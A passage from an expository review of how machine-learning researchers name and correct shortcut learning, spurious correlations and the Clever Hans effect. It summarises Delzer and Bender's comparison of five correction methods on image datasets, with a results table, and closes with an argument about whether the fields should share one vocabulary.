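Equating Clever Hans with shortcuts also loses the distinction between problems that come from the data and problems that come from the model. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examines models that look for unusual examples without learning from labels. It finds that many give correct answers based on the wrong features, and attributes this more to the models than to the data, because their structure prevents them from detecting the relevant features however much data they get. If the data contain no spurious correlation, this is not a shortcut by Steinmann and colleagues' definition, although they name anomaly detection as a task where Clever Hans behavior occurs. The remedy also differs, as the 2020 paper suggests combining several detectors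 so that their weaknesses cancel out.

Ye and colleagues group the field under "spurious correlations" and illustrate it with the horse Clever Hans. They treat shortcut learning, simplicity bias, group robustness and domain generalization (making models work on new kinds of data) as related areas. This puts methods with different names in one list, and the horse is a memorable example. But the scheme does not clearly distinguish properties of data from the behavior of models. Ye and colleagues describe shortcut learning as models' reliance on spurious correlations, then say in the next sentence that shortcuts "are essentially spurious correlations that hold in the training set". Without that distinction, it is easy to go from a correlation in the X-rays to a claim about what pneumonia models rely on. The vocabulary may not have caused their mistake about the metal token, however, since Delzer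 and Bender make a similar one.

Some language researchers arrange the words as a sequence, in which annotators leave artifacts and biases in the training data and models turn these into shortcuts. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* has a passage with a looser version, in which models exploit "spurious correlations", the resulting high scores are the "Clever Hans effect", and "biases" lead models to take a "shortcut". A sequence gives each word a role, and researchers can check each step. But it also makes the last step seem automatic, when a model trained on data with artifacts may still do much of the task properly. In Srikanth and Rudinger's test, for example, RoBERTa's predictions followed most of the edits to the premises. The sequence also has no obvious place for cues that come from the world, such as the higher rate of pneumonia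 among inpatients.

### Five correction methods on the same tasks

Delzer and Bender test more directly whether the communities are working on the same problem by applying correction methods from research on group robustness and on explainable AI to the same networks.

They used five image datasets, each with two classes and a cue with two values, which makes four groups. In Squares, a synthetic dataset, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background. Two datasets contain celebrities' faces. One uses the opacity of a watermark as the cue for smiling, and the other uses gender as the cue for blond hair. Camelyon17 contains breast cancer tissue from two hospitals whose images differ in color, much like the hospitals in the X-ray study. The fifth dataset contains the ovarian follicles.

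They built two versions of every dataset except the follicles, with 1,000 images in each version, which makes nine tests including the follicles. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, one class had both values of the cue equally often and the other had one value 98% of the time. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. On the symmetric Squares, an uncorrected network reached 97.5% accuracy on images like its training data but only 51.1% on a balanced test.

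Two of the correction methods, Deep Feature Reweighting and group DRO, come from group robustness, and the other three use explanations.

P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue, and removes it. If *a* is the representation of an image, *v* is that direction (with length 1) and *z* is the average representation of images without the cue, the corrected representation is

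*a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a*)*v* + (*v* · *z*)*v*

Suppose the representation is two numbers, (3, 5), and the second tracks the watermark. If images without a watermark average 1 on that number, the method changes (3, 5) to (3, 1). RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the same direction. CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation) edits images until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class changed. If only the watermark changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

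The table shows their results averaged over the nine tests. The score is the mean accuracy of the four groups, and the uncorrected networks average 64.7%.

| Method | Needs group labels | Average score | Change in individual tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Yes | 68.8% | −1.2 to +10.2 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.3% | +0.3 to +17.3 |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75.2% | +0.9 to +27.5 |
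| RR-ClArC | Yes | 78.9% | −0.3 to +28.5 |
| CFKD | No | 84.1% | 0 to +43.4 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine tests, but the comparison favors it. The teacher, which in practice would be a human expert, was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. They credit the method to earlier work by Bender and others. Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images the network hasn't seen, but here it usually had only 32 images, all from the original training set, and in most cases the network already classified them perfectly. With 372 follicle images, it came second, at 82.7% to CFKD's 83.9%.

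Group labels are a bigger obstacle than the averages suggest. Four of the methods require labels showing which images contain the cue, and these are rarely available. Delzer and Bender tried to get them from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, but obtained usable labels in only five of the nine tests, mostly by drawing the groups by hand. In one test, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to a small group belonged there. SpRAy also found cues that nobody had planned, such as a black bar on some tissue images. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's score on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than with no correction.

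These results partly support the claim of a shared problem. Methods from both communities improved the same networks on the same measure, usually without being adapted to the other community's idea of the problem. But Delzer and Bender built the similarity into the tests. Every task has two classes and one known cue, and they planted or strengthened the correlation in all of them except the follicles. The results show that the methods carry over between problems of this form, but not that everything people call a shortcut or a Clever Hans effect has this form. The anomaly detectors, which have no class labels, clearly don't. Delzer and Bender also tested only images, and they tested no method from invariant risk minimization, although they list it among the fragmented areas of research.

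### One vocabulary or several?

The best argument for keeping separate words is that they help readers decide what to do. A reader who sees "annotation artifact" knows to check the instructions the annotators received. "Confounder", in its causal sense, refers to a variable to hold constant. If Mount Sinai's managers heard only that their scans contained a spurious correlation, they wouldn't know whether to change the scanners, the labeling software or the network.

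Another argument for unifying the terms is that the different words keep researchers from finding each other's methods. According to Delzer and Bender, papers on new methods typically compare them with only a few others, and the standard benchmark collections don't yet include CFKD or RR-ClArC. Steinmann and colleagues give an example from computer security. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a mark, such as a colored patch, to some training images and gives them all the same label, so that the trained network produces that label whenever the patch appears. This is a deliberately planted spurious correlation. The methods security researchers use to detect it might also find accidental ones, but someone who searches only for "spurious correlation" may never see those methods.

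Both sides have a point, but a shared word alone would not make methods transferable. To use Deep Feature Reweighting, a researcher has to know the label, the cue and each image's group. A paper that states these can be useful to another community whatever it calls the problem, so it can keep the more specific word for the cue's origin. Mentioning the other communities' terms in the abstract would help readers find it.

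Even a close match between problems doesn't guarantee that a method will work. Camelyon17, where image color differs by hospital and predicts the diagnosis, has nearly the same structure as the pneumonia data. RR-ClArC raised the average score on the symmetric version of Camelyon17 from 55.3% to 81.3%, but on the asymmetric version, with the same hospitals and kind of tissue, it went from 75.4% to 75.1%.
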